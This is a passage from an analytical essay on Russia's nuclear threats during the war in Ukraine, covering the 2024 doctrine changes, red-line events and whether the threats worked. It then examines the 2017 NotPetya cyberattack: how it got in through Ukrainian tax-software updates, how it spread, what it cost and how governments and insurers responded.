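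Karaganov's position shifted slightly in 2024 when, according to Podvig, he accepted that Russia would have to explain any nuclear use beforehand to the "World Majority", Russian officials' term for the non-Western world. Consulting India and Brazil in advance would weaken the surprise and fear on which his strategy depends.

### The doctrine of November 2024

In May 2024 Russia announced exercises with tactical nuclear weapons, after France's president refused to rule out sending troops to Ukraine. Missile units near Ukraine practised collecting and loading training warheads, and Belarus joined in. *Russia's tactical nuke drills are Putin's latest effort to restore fear* (Meduza, 2024) interpreted the exercises as a hint that attacks deeper inside Russia might now justify a nuclear response. At the end of the month Biden let Ukraine fire American weapons at targets just inside Russia, near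 Kharkiv.

Putin previewed a new nuclear doctrine in September 2024 to replace the one from June 2020, and signed it on 19 November. That same day Ukraine made its first strike inside Russia with ATACMS, an American ballistic missile with a range of up to 300 kilometres.

| Subject | 2020 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional attack on Russia | Nuclear use if "the very existence of the state is in jeopardy" | Nuclear use if the attack creates a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
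| Conventional attack on Belarus | Not mentioned | Same condition as for Russia |
| Attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's help | Not mentioned | Counts as a joint attack by both |
| Attack by one member of an alliance | Not mentioned | Counts as aggression by the whole alliance |
| Warning of attack | Reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies | Also reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross Russia's border |
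| Nuclear, chemical or biological attack | Against Russia or its allies | Also against Russian forces or facilities abroad |
| Action against sites needed for nuclear retaliation | A condition for nuclear use | Unchanged |
| Isolating part of Russia's territory | Not mentioned | Among the dangers that nuclear deterrence should counter, but not among the conditions for use |

The new conventional clause lowers the declared threshold, because a state can face a serious threat to its territory without being close to collapse. It also brings the doctrine into line with Putin's speech of September 2022, in which he threatened nuclear use over territorial integrity when the doctrine did not allow it. Podvig takes the revision as a sign that Russian leaders knew their earlier case for such threats was weak. He doubts that the case is much stronger now, because almost no other government recognises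 Russia's annexations.

The joint-attack clause describes Ukraine and its suppliers without naming them. It is presumably meant to make Western leaders feel that they would be targets too. A joint attack must still meet the other conditions for a nuclear response, and nobody has defined "critical" or "mass".

The clause that Putin left unchanged in Russia's nuclear doctrine may matter most for cyber operations. It warns enemies against *vozdeistvie* on sites needed for nuclear retaliation. The Russian word means any action that affects something, which is broader than "attack", so it could include a hacker disabling part of the command system.

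The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* expects the revisions to Russia's nuclear doctrine to make it easier to use non-strategic weapons in a long confrontation with the West. It adds that Putin would make the decision regardless of the doctrine. This limits what anyone can learn from comparing clauses, but the comparison still has some use because Russian officials have repeatedly cited the text to justify themselves, and foreign governments have held them to it.

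On 21 November, two days after signing the doctrine, Putin ordered a strike with a new missile, the Oreshnik, on a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads and could reach most of Europe, but the six warheads released in this strike seem to have contained no explosives. Russia notified the United States about 30 minutes before the launch, which reduced the risk that American officials would mistake it for a nuclear attack. Putin called the strike a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles, and claimed a right to attack military sites in countries that allowed such use. Ukraine fired more ATACMS into Russia within days, and Russia did not attack any NATO country.

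Russia's use of the Oreshnik missile is a good example of a state advertising a high risk while limiting the risk it creates. Russia chose a weapon designed to make Europeans think of nuclear war, but fired it at Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and notified Washington beforehand.

### Events that seemed to meet the conditions

Between May 2024 and June 2025, Ukraine took several actions that came close to the wording of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of them.

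In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar near Armavir, in southern Russia, that watches for incoming ballistic missiles. This attack probably came closest to meeting the clause on sites needed for nuclear retaliation. American officials told Ukraine they were worried. Ukraine's interest in the radar was mainly conventional, because the radar may also have tracked Ukrainian missiles and drones. But a Russian officer could not have been sure of Ukraine's motive, which is the usual problem with entanglement.

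On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region, and at the peak held more than 1,000 square kilometres. Foreign forces had not occupied Russian land on this scale since the Second World War. The invasion did not threaten the existence of the state, so the 2020 doctrine hardly applied. But Ukrainian soldiers were still there when Putin signed the new doctrine, with its clause on territorial integrity. He called the campaign to remove them a counter-terrorist operation and brought in North Korean soldiers. The campaign lasted until the spring of 2025.

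Ukraine began firing Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, and these strikes fit the joint-attack clause of Russia's nuclear doctrine almost exactly. Putin had said in September that NATO specialists would have to help aim the missiles, and that this would make NATO a party to the war. Russia responded to the strikes by firing an Oreshnik ballistic missile at Ukraine.

Ukraine's drone raids have grown so large that they could count as a mass launch under the new warning clause. Russia said it shot down 337 drones in one night in March 2025. If Russian officials had applied the clause literally, they would have had a case for nuclear use several times a month.

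On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked five air bases with 117 drones, which it had smuggled across Russia in lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, including strategic bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Putin told Trump by phone that Russia would have to respond, and Russia launched heavy conventional attacks on Ukrainian cities. The raid did not come close to disarming Russia, which could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles.

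Stulberg worries that if Ukraine used such raids to gradually destroy part of Russia's nuclear force, Russian planners might come to fear that their deterrent was weakening and think a limited first strike worth the risk. There is no sign that they have reached that point. But the raid showed that cheap drones could damage a nuclear force thousands of kilometres from the front, and other countries near Russia are acquiring long-range weapons.

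Russia's behaviour over these thirteen months supports two conclusions. First, meeting one of its published conditions permits nuclear use but does not mean that it will follow. Second, Russia's real threshold is well above the declared one, at least for setbacks that its army can eventually reverse.

### New weapons and new warnings, 2025 and 2026

Trump, who became president again in January 2025, has reacted to Russian threats differently from Biden. That summer Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Trump online of the Soviet "Dead Hand" system. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to be positioned closer to Russia, though nobody outside the US Navy could check whether any submarine moved.

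In October 2025 Russia tested two nuclear-powered weapons, the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Burevestnik can in theory fly almost without limit, and Russia's chief of staff said it had covered 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The Jamestown Foundation's *Nuclear Means Come to Front of Putin's Long-War Strategy* argues that Putin announced the Burevestnik test on 26 October to win back Trump's attention, after the United States had just cancelled a summit in Budapest because Putin refused a ceasefire. Trump appeared unconcerned by the announcement.

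Within days Trump announced that he had told officials to start testing nuclear weapons. On 5 November Putin asked his officials to propose first steps towards Russian tests, according to CSIS's *Russia's Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling*. Putin had wanted to negotiate, but the result was a limited arms race. In *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, Desyatnikov (2026) concludes that Putin's nuclear threats had worked on Biden but backfired with Trump.

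Russia fired another Oreshnik missile in January 2026, at western Ukraine. By the summer the Russian army had suffered further setbacks, and Stulberg saw Ukraine's growing strikes inside Russia as a reason to take the nuclear threats more seriously.

The next warning concerned Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic that Poland and Lithuania separate from the rest of the country. At the end of September, Russian embassies in Ireland, Britain and Belgium said that Russia was ready to use its whole arsenal if NATO tried to cut the region off. Meduza's *Russia threatens NATO with a nuclear strike* (2026) quotes the embassy in Dublin, which cited only unspecified "reports coming in" of a planned blockade. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, referred to statements from Poland and said that diplomats were reminding Europe's "hotheads" of Russia's official documents, according to the government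 newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Those documents only partly cover the case, because Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine treats the isolation of Russian territory as a danger to deter but not as a condition for nuclear use.

Putin addressed the subject on 1 October at the Valdai forum, an annual meeting with foreign experts. *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports his warning that retaliation and counter-retaliation lead to "a fatal point of no return". According to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), he said that a gun on the wall will eventually fire, and that everyone should bear this in mind and avoid it. The newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reports that he also described the Kaliningrad statement as a response to Western intimidation, not intimidation itself.

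Listeners could take these remarks as a plea for caution or a threat, and Putin probably meant both. Perkovich observes that leaders gain by relieving nuclear fear as well as by raising it. A leader who first frightens an audience and then calls for calm can therefore gain both ways. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that Putin does not want a nuclear war but wants people to worry about one so that he can coerce them.

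In mid-November Putin, Trump and Xi signed a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. On 23 November Medvedev published an article in the Moscow Journal of International Law claiming that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. He added that Russia weighs all the circumstances and responds in proportion to the damage, and that it had not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine because it had not needed to. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) presents the article as a warning that the threshold had been passed, which is stronger than what Medvedev wrote.

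More significantly, Medvedev claims that the doctrine in effect allows a *preventive* strike when the state's existence is in danger or Russia has suffered unacceptable damage, according to the state broadcaster's website Vesti (2026). He bases this partly on a passage about non-nuclear attacks that could cause industrial or environmental disasters. But that passage, like the one on isolated territory, is in the doctrine's list of dangers, not its conditions for use, which mention attacks that have begun or launches that Russia has detected.

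In a second Vesti report, Medvedev also cites a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The court could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Medvedev takes this to mean that international bodies do not consider such use unlawful, which is more than the court said. The opinion also found that nuclear use would generally break the laws of war. It is also hard to call Russia's actions self-defence in a war it began by invading Ukraine.

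Medvedev has little direct power, and his article did not change policy. But when hardliners proposed a lower threshold for nuclear use in 2023, Putin said the doctrine needed no change, and a year later he changed it. Medvedev's argument for preventive strikes could also become policy later.

### What Russian strategists mean by deterrence

Part of the confusion over Russian threats comes from the word "deterrence". In Western theory, which owes a lot to Schelling, deterrence means threatening to punish someone so that they don't start something. Making them stop or undo something is *compellence*, which is harder. Deterrence in this sense has failed once the other side acts.

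The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means holding back or restraining. *Strategic deterrence*, as Russian documents use the term, continues in peace and war. It combines nuclear and conventional weapons with diplomacy, economic pressure and information campaigns, which Russian writers consider to include hacking. Kristin Ven Bruusgaard showed in *Russian Strategic Deterrence* (2016) that the concept covers what Westerners call deterrence, compellence and containment. A chapter in the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The Future Russian Way of War* argues that the war has broadened the concept further, and that Russian leaders now rely more actively on nuclear weapons to settle conflicts on their own terms.

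Russian planners may consider a warning successful if the West took eight months to cross the red line, gave fewer missiles or limited their use. A Western analyst who sees Ukraine cross the same line unpunished concludes that deterrence has failed. Oreshnik fits the Russian approach, since a conventional strike with a nuclear-capable missile adds pressure without using a nuclear weapon. Stulberg likewise warns that red lines mean something different in Russian coercion.

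The difference between the Russian and American approaches is easy to exaggerate. American administrations also mix threats with sanctions and diplomacy, and Schelling's brinkmanship, too, is a way of adjusting pressure over time. A broad definition is also convenient for Russian officials, who can describe almost any result as a partial success.

Russian strategists also sort wars by size, which affects when they expect to use nuclear weapons. *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report on this subject by Ian Anthony of FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. Russia planned the invasion as a *local* war that it would win without nuclear weapons. Russian doctrine allows for their use in a *regional* war against one or more NATO members, and they would be central in a *large-scale* war. Having failed to defeat Ukraine, Russia's leaders increasingly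 describe the war as a struggle against Europe or the whole West, which blurs these categories. Anthony thinks there is a serious debate inside Russia about what its nuclear weapons are for.

American officials long believed that Russia had a strategy of "escalate to de-escalate", in which it would use a nuclear weapon early to end a conventional war on favorable terms. Podvig contrasts that belief with Russia's written doctrine, which set a high threshold for nuclear use. Russia's retreats in 2022 without a nuclear strike are also some evidence against the belief, but not a full test of it. If Anthony's account of the three kinds of war is right, such a strategy would apply to a regional war with NATO, which Russia has not fought.

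### Did the threats work?

Many Western analysts now think that Russia has been bluffing. Putin and his officials have made more than a hundred threats, but nobody has found evidence of a warhead being prepared for use. Russia has lost annexed land, part of Kursk and some of its strategic bombers without using a nuclear weapon. A tactical warhead would do limited military damage to Ukrainian troops spread over a long front, and using one might lose Russia the support of China and India. Blank (2025) argues in *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness* that the threats only partly deterred the West. Podvig concludes from the episode that nuclear weapons are close to unusable, because the circumstances that might justify them in theory did not arise in practice, and other governments rejected Russia's attempts to broaden the definition of those circumstances.

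However, a string of safe outcomes is weak evidence here, as it was for the India–Pakistan crises. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that Russia would never use a nuclear weapon and that each major step by Ukraine or the West carries a 5 per cent chance that it will. After ten steps without nuclear use, the second view is still about 37 per cent likely. The steps were also not a random sample, since Western governments chose small ones, partly because they feared large ones.

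Other analysts think the threats succeeded because they slowed Western aid. Giles (2023), in *Russian nuclear intimidation*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, credits them with substantial success and notes that Western leaders openly cited the risk of escalation when they withheld weapons. ATACMS is the clearest case. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States was withholding the missiles partly to avoid a third world war. Ukraine first used a shorter-range version in October 2023 and could not fire ATACMS into Russia until November 2024. Western governments also refused to send tanks and F-16 fighters before eventually delivering them.

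*Russia, nuclear threats, and nuclear signaling*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, describes the threats as a limited success because they slowed Western decisions but never stopped the flow of arms to Ukraine. Re: Russia's *The Doctrine of Nuclear Non-Deterrence* (2024) goes further, describing the threats as an organised campaign that effectively limited the quantity and quality of the arms Ukraine received. But the Estonian service reports that Russian leaders were frustrated with the results. These judgements are compatible if the Kremlin had hoped to end Western support altogether.

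It's hard to say how much of the delay the threats caused. The United States had limited stocks of ATACMS, pilots needed months of training for the F-16, and some governments worried about the cost. Biden's officials might have been cautious about a nuclear-armed Russia even if Putin had never mentioned his arsenal. But fear of a world war was probably one reason for the delay, since a national security adviser cited it.

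The critical-risk formula shows how a threat that almost nobody believes could still cause a delay. Suppose a government can send a weapon now or in six months. If it sends the weapon now and Russia does nothing, it gains v = 1. If it waits, it loses only c = 1, because most of the harm falls on Ukraine. Disaster would mean a loss of D = 1000. The critical risk, which is the highest chance of disaster at which the government would still send the weapon now, is then 2/1001, or about 0.2 per cent. A government that thought Russia was 99 per cent likely to be bluffing would still wait. But if waiting meant that Ukraine would collapse, so that c = 100, the critical risk would be about 10 per cent and the same government would send the weapon. The numbers are invented, but the results fit the way Western governments hesitated over each new system and hurried when Ukraine was in trouble.

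Russia's threats worked at first, but the more often Russia threatened and did nothing, the less risk each new threat conveyed. By late 2024, Western governments were approving measures they had ruled out in 2022.

A third view is that the danger was real in autumn 2022 and could return. Perkovich, who dismisses most of the threats, thinks Russian military leaders may have been setting the stage for nuclear use then. Burns and Biden had access to secret intelligence and took the danger seriously, and according to Woodward, Austin did too. Outsiders cannot check that intelligence, and American officials had some interest in emphasising a crisis they had handled well. But they also had reasons to play it down, since frightened voters might have opposed helping Ukraine.

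Whether the danger could return depends mostly on what defeat would mean to Putin. Podvig argues that the war cannot threaten Russia's existence, because Russia can end it at any time by withdrawing. That is true of the country, but the war may still threaten Putin himself. Anthony warns that a Russian defeat could cause instability at home, and that the regime might then see escalation as necessary, even against the European countries that support Ukraine.

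There is little evidence about how Putin behaves when his power is in danger. The nearest case is June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. Putin called it treason in the morning and accepted a deal by the evening, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. Nuclear weapons could not have helped to defeat this domestic revolt, so it is weak evidence of how Putin would respond to losing a war. He lost the city of Kherson without using a nuclear weapon, but that loss never put his hold on power in doubt.

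## NotPetya and its damage outside Ukraine

Russian military hackers released NotPetya on 27 June 2017 without warning, whereas Russia notified the United States before it fired the Oreshnik missile at Dnipro in 2024. NotPetya was a *wiper*, which is malicious software that destroys data. The hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it damaged organisations in about 65 countries, including Russia. It is the standard example of *collateral damage* from a cyber operation, meaning harm to systems other than its targets. Whether it is also good evidence of Russia's escalation tolerance depends on what the hackers expected to happen.

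### How the attack worked

The fullest official account of NotPetya is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), an indictment of six officers in Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. According to the indictment, the unit had cut off electricity to more than 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later.

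The hackers reached their victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to file taxes. The hackers broke into the maker's systems and hid a backdoor, a secret way to control a computer, in updates released in April, May and June 2017. On 27 June, for a little over three hours, they diverted the update requests that customers' computers regularly sent to the maker's server. The requests went instead to the hackers' own server in France, which sent back NotPetya. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that the malware itself arrived on 22 June and lay dormant for five days. The prosecutors, who traced the diverted traffic, say that the 22 June update delivered only the backdoor.

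NotPetya spread from each infected computer across the local network. It stole passwords from the computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines. It also exploited Windows flaws revealed in the US National Security Agency (NSA) leak that had made WannaCry possible six weeks earlier. Microsoft had published a fix in March, but NotPetya could still get into a fully updated computer with a stolen administrator's password. Roel Schouwenberg, a malware researcher, argued in Vice that NotPetya spread mainly through stolen passwords and would have spread about as well without the NSA tools.

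NotPetya then encrypted the computer's files, restarted it and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. Victims who paid could not get their data back, because even the hackers had no way to recover it. Within a week ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), a security company's study of the malware, concluded that the hackers meant to cause damage and that the ransom demand was a disguise.

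### How it left Ukraine

M.E.Doc was one of only two tax programs approved for companies that worked with the Ukrainian government, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, who reviewed the case for a European database of cyber incidents. About 80 per cent of businesses in Ukraine used it, including the local offices of foreign companies. An attack through M.E.Doc was therefore bound to infect some foreign companies, even if it spread no further than their Ukrainian offices.

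NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine because many multinationals ran their offices on one network with few internal barriers. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa. An administrator logged in to the infected server on 26 June, which let NotPetya steal that person's password the next day. The malware then crossed Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes and disabled it within about an hour.

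Companies also connect their networks to those of suppliers and customers, often over encrypted links called VPNs. NotPetya got into Heritage Valley, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania, through a link to another infected organisation just over two hours after the hackers started sending out the malware.

Nothing in NotPetya confined it to Ukraine, and the hackers could not recall it after its release. But it searched only connected networks for new victims, while WannaCry searched the whole internet. The hackers may have thought this would keep most of the damage among M.E.Doc's customers.

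### What it cost

Ukraine had about 75 per cent of the reported NotPetya infections. The malware disrupted the country's banks, airports, metro and power companies, and Insurance Journal (2019) reports that it also hit the radiation-monitoring system at Chernobyl.

At Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, 17 of 76 port terminals could not operate their cranes or gates normally. The company replaced between 45,000 and 49,000 computers. It also lost all but one of the roughly 150 servers that held the map of its network and its users' permissions. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before NotPetya arrived. Staff carried the data to Britain by hand because the office's internet connection was too slow to send it. Full recovery took nearly two months, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg,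 Stepan and Neary, 2021).

NotPetya infected the American drug maker Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office, and the company had to interrupt production, including vaccine production. Heritage Valley lost access to its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, and doctors had to repeat laboratory tests before operations.

Estimates of these companies' losses vary widely, partly because they measure different things. American prosecutors counted what victims spent on response and recovery, while Verisk, an insurance-data company, tried to estimate the full economic effect on FedEx, which owned the delivery company TNT Express. Merck's figures range from its early costs to the much larger sum it claimed from insurers. The Carnegie Endowment and Leader's Edge, an insurance magazine, give other totals.

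| Company | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merck | More than $500 million (U.S. Department of Justice) | $1.3 billion (Carnegie Endowment) |
| TNT Express | About $400 million (U.S. Department of Justice) | About $1 billion (Verisk) |
| Maersk | $250 million to $300 million (Steinberg and colleagues) | $350 million (Idaho National Laboratory) |
| Mondelēz (food) | $188 million (Leader's Edge) | None |
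| Heritage Valley | More than $2 million (U.S. Department of Justice) | None |

The usual estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage, $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. The White House has not published its calculation, and its February 2018 statement mentioned only "billions of dollars". Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, tried to rebuild the total from public data in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. He found $4.9 billion, made up of about $1.7 billion for Merck, $1 billion for FedEx, $300 million for Maersk, up to $560 million for Ukraine and $1.3 billion for other named companies. He assumed that victims who published no figure had lost little.

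His count may be too low because it leaves out most of the victims' customers. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the disruption spread from the infected companies to firms that bought from them, quadrupling the initial fall in profits. Firms with few alternative suppliers lost the most. The true total could therefore be near or above $10 billion, but nobody has shown that it is.

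The estimate that NotPetya cost Ukraine 0.5 per cent of GDP is poorly supported. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces it to the finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, who said the loss might reach that level on the boldest assumption. Later writers repeated this upper limit as if it were a measurement. Johansmeyer thinks the loss could have been as low as $200 million, but that figure is no more reliable, because it assumes that NotPetya cost Ukraine at least 0.2 per cent of GDP, the level at which insurance scholars consider a cyberattack economically significant.

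Johansmeyer bases his estimate of Russia's losses on Maersk and Merck, whose losses he puts at between 0.65 and 1 per cent of their annual revenue. At the same rates, the oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank would together have lost $880 million to $1.4 billion. Because Rosneft and Sberbank kept operating, he counts only a fifth of the lower figure, about $180 million, and adds $65 million for 18 smaller victims, for a total of about $245 million. He admits that the fraction is arbitrary, but even after tripling the total he gets less than 0.05 per cent of Russia's GDP.

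If these estimates are roughly right, Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections but at most 11 per cent of the losses that Johansmeyer could trace. Large Western companies had more to lose and published more about their losses, but most of the known damage was still collateral.

### A warning to companies?

Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia wanted to punish foreign companies for working in Ukraine, as well as Ukrainian ones. Schouwenberg complained that reporters had hardly considered this possibility. He thought the GRU's hackers knew Ukraine well and would have realised that foreign companies were exposed, and he saw no evidence that the hackers had tried to spare those companies. He also suspected that they had included the NSA's tools to direct blame at the United States, but he accepted that nobody could prove a motive without seeing the GRU's plans.

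The choice of M.E.Doc fits this explanation, because the companies that use Ukrainian tax software are almost exactly those that do business in Ukraine, but it would have suited an attack on Ukraine's economy alone just as well. The attack came on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, which suggests that the intended audience was Ukrainian. Satter, Olsen and Bajak (2017) quoted security researchers who thought two days after the attack that its purpose was to cause as much havoc as possible in Ukraine.

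A warning also has to be recognisable, but the GRU disguised NotPetya as a crime, Russia denied responsibility, and the malware damaged Russian companies too. Companies don't need proof to be frightened, so a deniable threat might still have kept some of them out of Ukraine. But there is no direct evidence that the GRU intended this effect, or that it sent foreign companies any message after the attack.

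### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a different explanation, in which the scale of the damage was an accident. He compares hacking to older forms of subversion, such as placing spies inside an institution, because hackers also work by secretly exploiting someone else's system. This takes time and care, and it forces them to trade off three things:

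- *speed*, the time from starting an operation to producing an effect;
- *intensity*, which combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets;
- *control* over the system they have entered and over the effects they produce there.

In cyber operations, improving speed, the size of effects or control tends to worsen the other two, so a group that wants large effects quickly will usually have to accept less control.

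Sandworm took about six months to develop NotPetya, which was destructive and self-spreading. By Maschmeyer's account, the hackers could neither predict nor control it after its release. It also brought little political benefit, since Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union. Four months later Sandworm released BadRabbit, which used much of the same code, but victims had to click on a fake software update and the encryption was reversible. BadRabbit took about a year to develop, hit roughly 200 targets and had no important effect.

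Some of the evidence that NotPetya's spread was a mistake is weaker than it looks. Maschmeyer writes that M.E.Doc's maker surprised the hackers with a clean update a few days before the attack. ESET, his source, dates that update to 17 May and uses it to explain why earlier ransomware from the same group had infected so few computers. ESET found no such mishap in June and described the operation as "thoroughly well-planned and well-executed". BadRabbit's safeguards may not be a lesson learned from NotPetya either, because Maschmeyer dates the start of BadRabbit's development to September 2016, before work on NotPetya began. The hackers could have added the safeguards later or planned a more controlled attack from the start.

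The trade-off between speed, effect and control is plausible, though Maschmeyer tests it on only five operations by Russian hackers against one country. If it holds more widely, it changes what we can infer about Russia from NotPetya. Any state that wanted a large effect in six months would have had to give up some control, but a more cautious government might have taken longer or settled for a smaller effect.

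### What the hackers knew

The backdoor gave the hackers a good idea of which organisations they were about to attack. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has a registration number, and the backdoor collected these numbers from M.E.Doc and sent them to the update server. The indictment alleges that the hackers looked up some of the numbers to find out which organisations had the backdoor. ESET pointed out that this information would have let the hackers deal with each organisation separately. Instead, they sent NotPetya to the computers that requested an update during those three hours.

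The officers could therefore have known that M.E.Doc's users included foreign companies. They did not necessarily know how each company's Ukrainian office connected to the rest of its network, and they could not have learned this from registration numbers. After the recent WannaCry attack, they knew how far a worm could spread, but NotPetya spread differently, so they may have expected it not to travel as far.

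American prosecutors took the harshest view that the evidence allows. They accused the unit of acting for Russia's benefit "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties and critical infrastructure worldwide", and alleged that several of the officers celebrated after releasing NotPetya. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), John Demers, then the department's head of national security, said Russia had caused unprecedented damage for "small tactical advantages". No court has tested these accusations. The celebration is also ambiguous, because the officers had crippled much of Ukraine that day and may have been celebrating that rather than the damage elsewhere.

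If the officers had known that NotPetya would infect Russian companies such as Rosneft, they would probably have tried to protect them. The Cipher Brief's *Sanctions for NotPetya?* blamed hubris and argued that somebody at the GRU must have thought the malware would run only in Ukraine. That is hard to believe of people who had spent months studying M.E.Doc and its customers.

The officers probably knew some foreign companies would suffer and did not care, but misjudged how many and how badly. That is recklessness, which is worse than an honest mistake and different from a plan to attack the West. No public evidence shows whether Putin or anyone else outside the military approved the design, so the recklessness may have been the unit's own.

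### The response

ESET linked the attack to Sandworm within days, but governments took much longer. In January 2018 the CIA attributed it to GRU hackers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. On 15 February 2018 Britain and then the United States publicly blamed the Russian military, with support from Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark and others. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too, Fortune (2018) reported.

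The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018, in a package that also punished Russia for interfering in the 2016 American election. The GRU was already under American sanctions, so the new ones added little. The European Union sanctioned the unit in July 2020, and the American indictment of six Russian officers followed in October. Russia is very unlikely to hand them over.

No government called NotPetya a use of force under the UN Charter, although legal scholars discussed whether it qualified. Among the governments and organizations that condemned it, only Estonia and later the EU mentioned international law. Governments' caution probably made escalation less likely, but it left unclear what kind of cyberattack they would treat as an act of war.

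Merck and Mondelēz had policies that covered damage to data, but their insurers refused to pay for NotPetya losses, citing an exclusion for warlike acts by a government. In 2021 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and Merck settled with its remaining insurers in January 2024. Mondelēz had settled in 2022. Asia Insurance Review reported that insured losses had reached $3 billion by late 2018, mostly under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. Insurers and shareholders therefore paid for much of the damage, and Russia paid nothing. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment notes that Western governments promised to hold Russia accountable but did not help the companies.

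### Did Russia learn that such damage is affordable?

Johansmeyer argues that Russia faced no consequences serious enough to change its calculations. Maschmeyer considers the sanctions and indictments significant consequences that the GRU had not foreseen. Johansmeyer's interpretation of the same facts is more convincing, because travel bans and frozen assets mean little to officers who live in Russia and work for an agency that the United States had already sanctioned.

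Days after the attribution, The Cipher Brief carried a warning that strong words without penalties would encourage Russia and others to repeat such attacks. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes a similarly pessimistic view, that two decades of state cyberattacks have worked like a ratchet, with each new level of aggression becoming normal. Sandworm's record partly supports this view. The indictment blames the unit for disrupting the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018 and for an attack in October 2019 that defaced about 15,000 Georgian websites. The Olympic attack came six days before the British and American statements, when nobody had yet punished Russia for NotPetya, but the attack on Georgia came after the sanctions.

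On the other hand, neither operation spread around the world. If the GRU had concluded that worldwide damage would bring Russia no consequences, it would have had little reason to narrow its next operations. It may instead have decided that uncontrolled spread was useless even if the consequences were small, since the damage to Maersk did nothing to change Ukraine's policy.

Even if Russia learned that it could cause such damage without serious consequences, that would not mean it had become willing to take greater risks. In the critical-risk formula, a mild response lowers the leaders' estimate of r but does not change D, the harm they would suffer in a disaster. A government that learned this lesson might launch more attacks like NotPetya while fearing nuclear war as much as before.

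### From economic damage to nuclear risk

NotPetya may not show a willingness to risk nuclear war, because its planners probably saw almost no chance that it would lead to one. Suppose a leader would gain v = 1 from the attack, lose nothing by calling it off (c = 0), and lose D = 1000 in a nuclear war. The critical risk, which is the highest chance of nuclear war the leader would accept, is then 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. This leader is quite cautious, but would still approve NotPetya if the chance of its leading to nuclear war seemed to be one in a million. A leader with a critical risk of 50 per cent would approve it too, so we cannot tell from the attack which kind of leader approved it.

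NotPetya also harmed mostly people outside Russia. A leader may be indifferent to what happens to Danish shareholders and American patients and still care a great deal about being killed in a nuclear war. Russia's behaviour fits this distinction, since its government accepted worldwide economic damage from NotPetya but later withdrew from Kherson without using a nuclear weapon.

Some evidence suggests a link between a country's nuclear doctrine and the risks it takes in cyber operations. Russia and North Korea released the two most damaging worms of 2017, and both threaten to use nuclear weapons first. China's Volt Typhoon hackers, by contrast, were careful, and China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. One would expect this pattern if some governments were more willing to take risks in general. But three countries are a small sample, and the United States fits badly. It reserves the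 option of first use, yet its Stuxnet worm, which spread widely, was built to damage only Iranian machinery. Russia and North Korea also face stronger enemies, which could explain both their nuclear doctrines and their hacking even if they are no more inclined to take risks than other governments.

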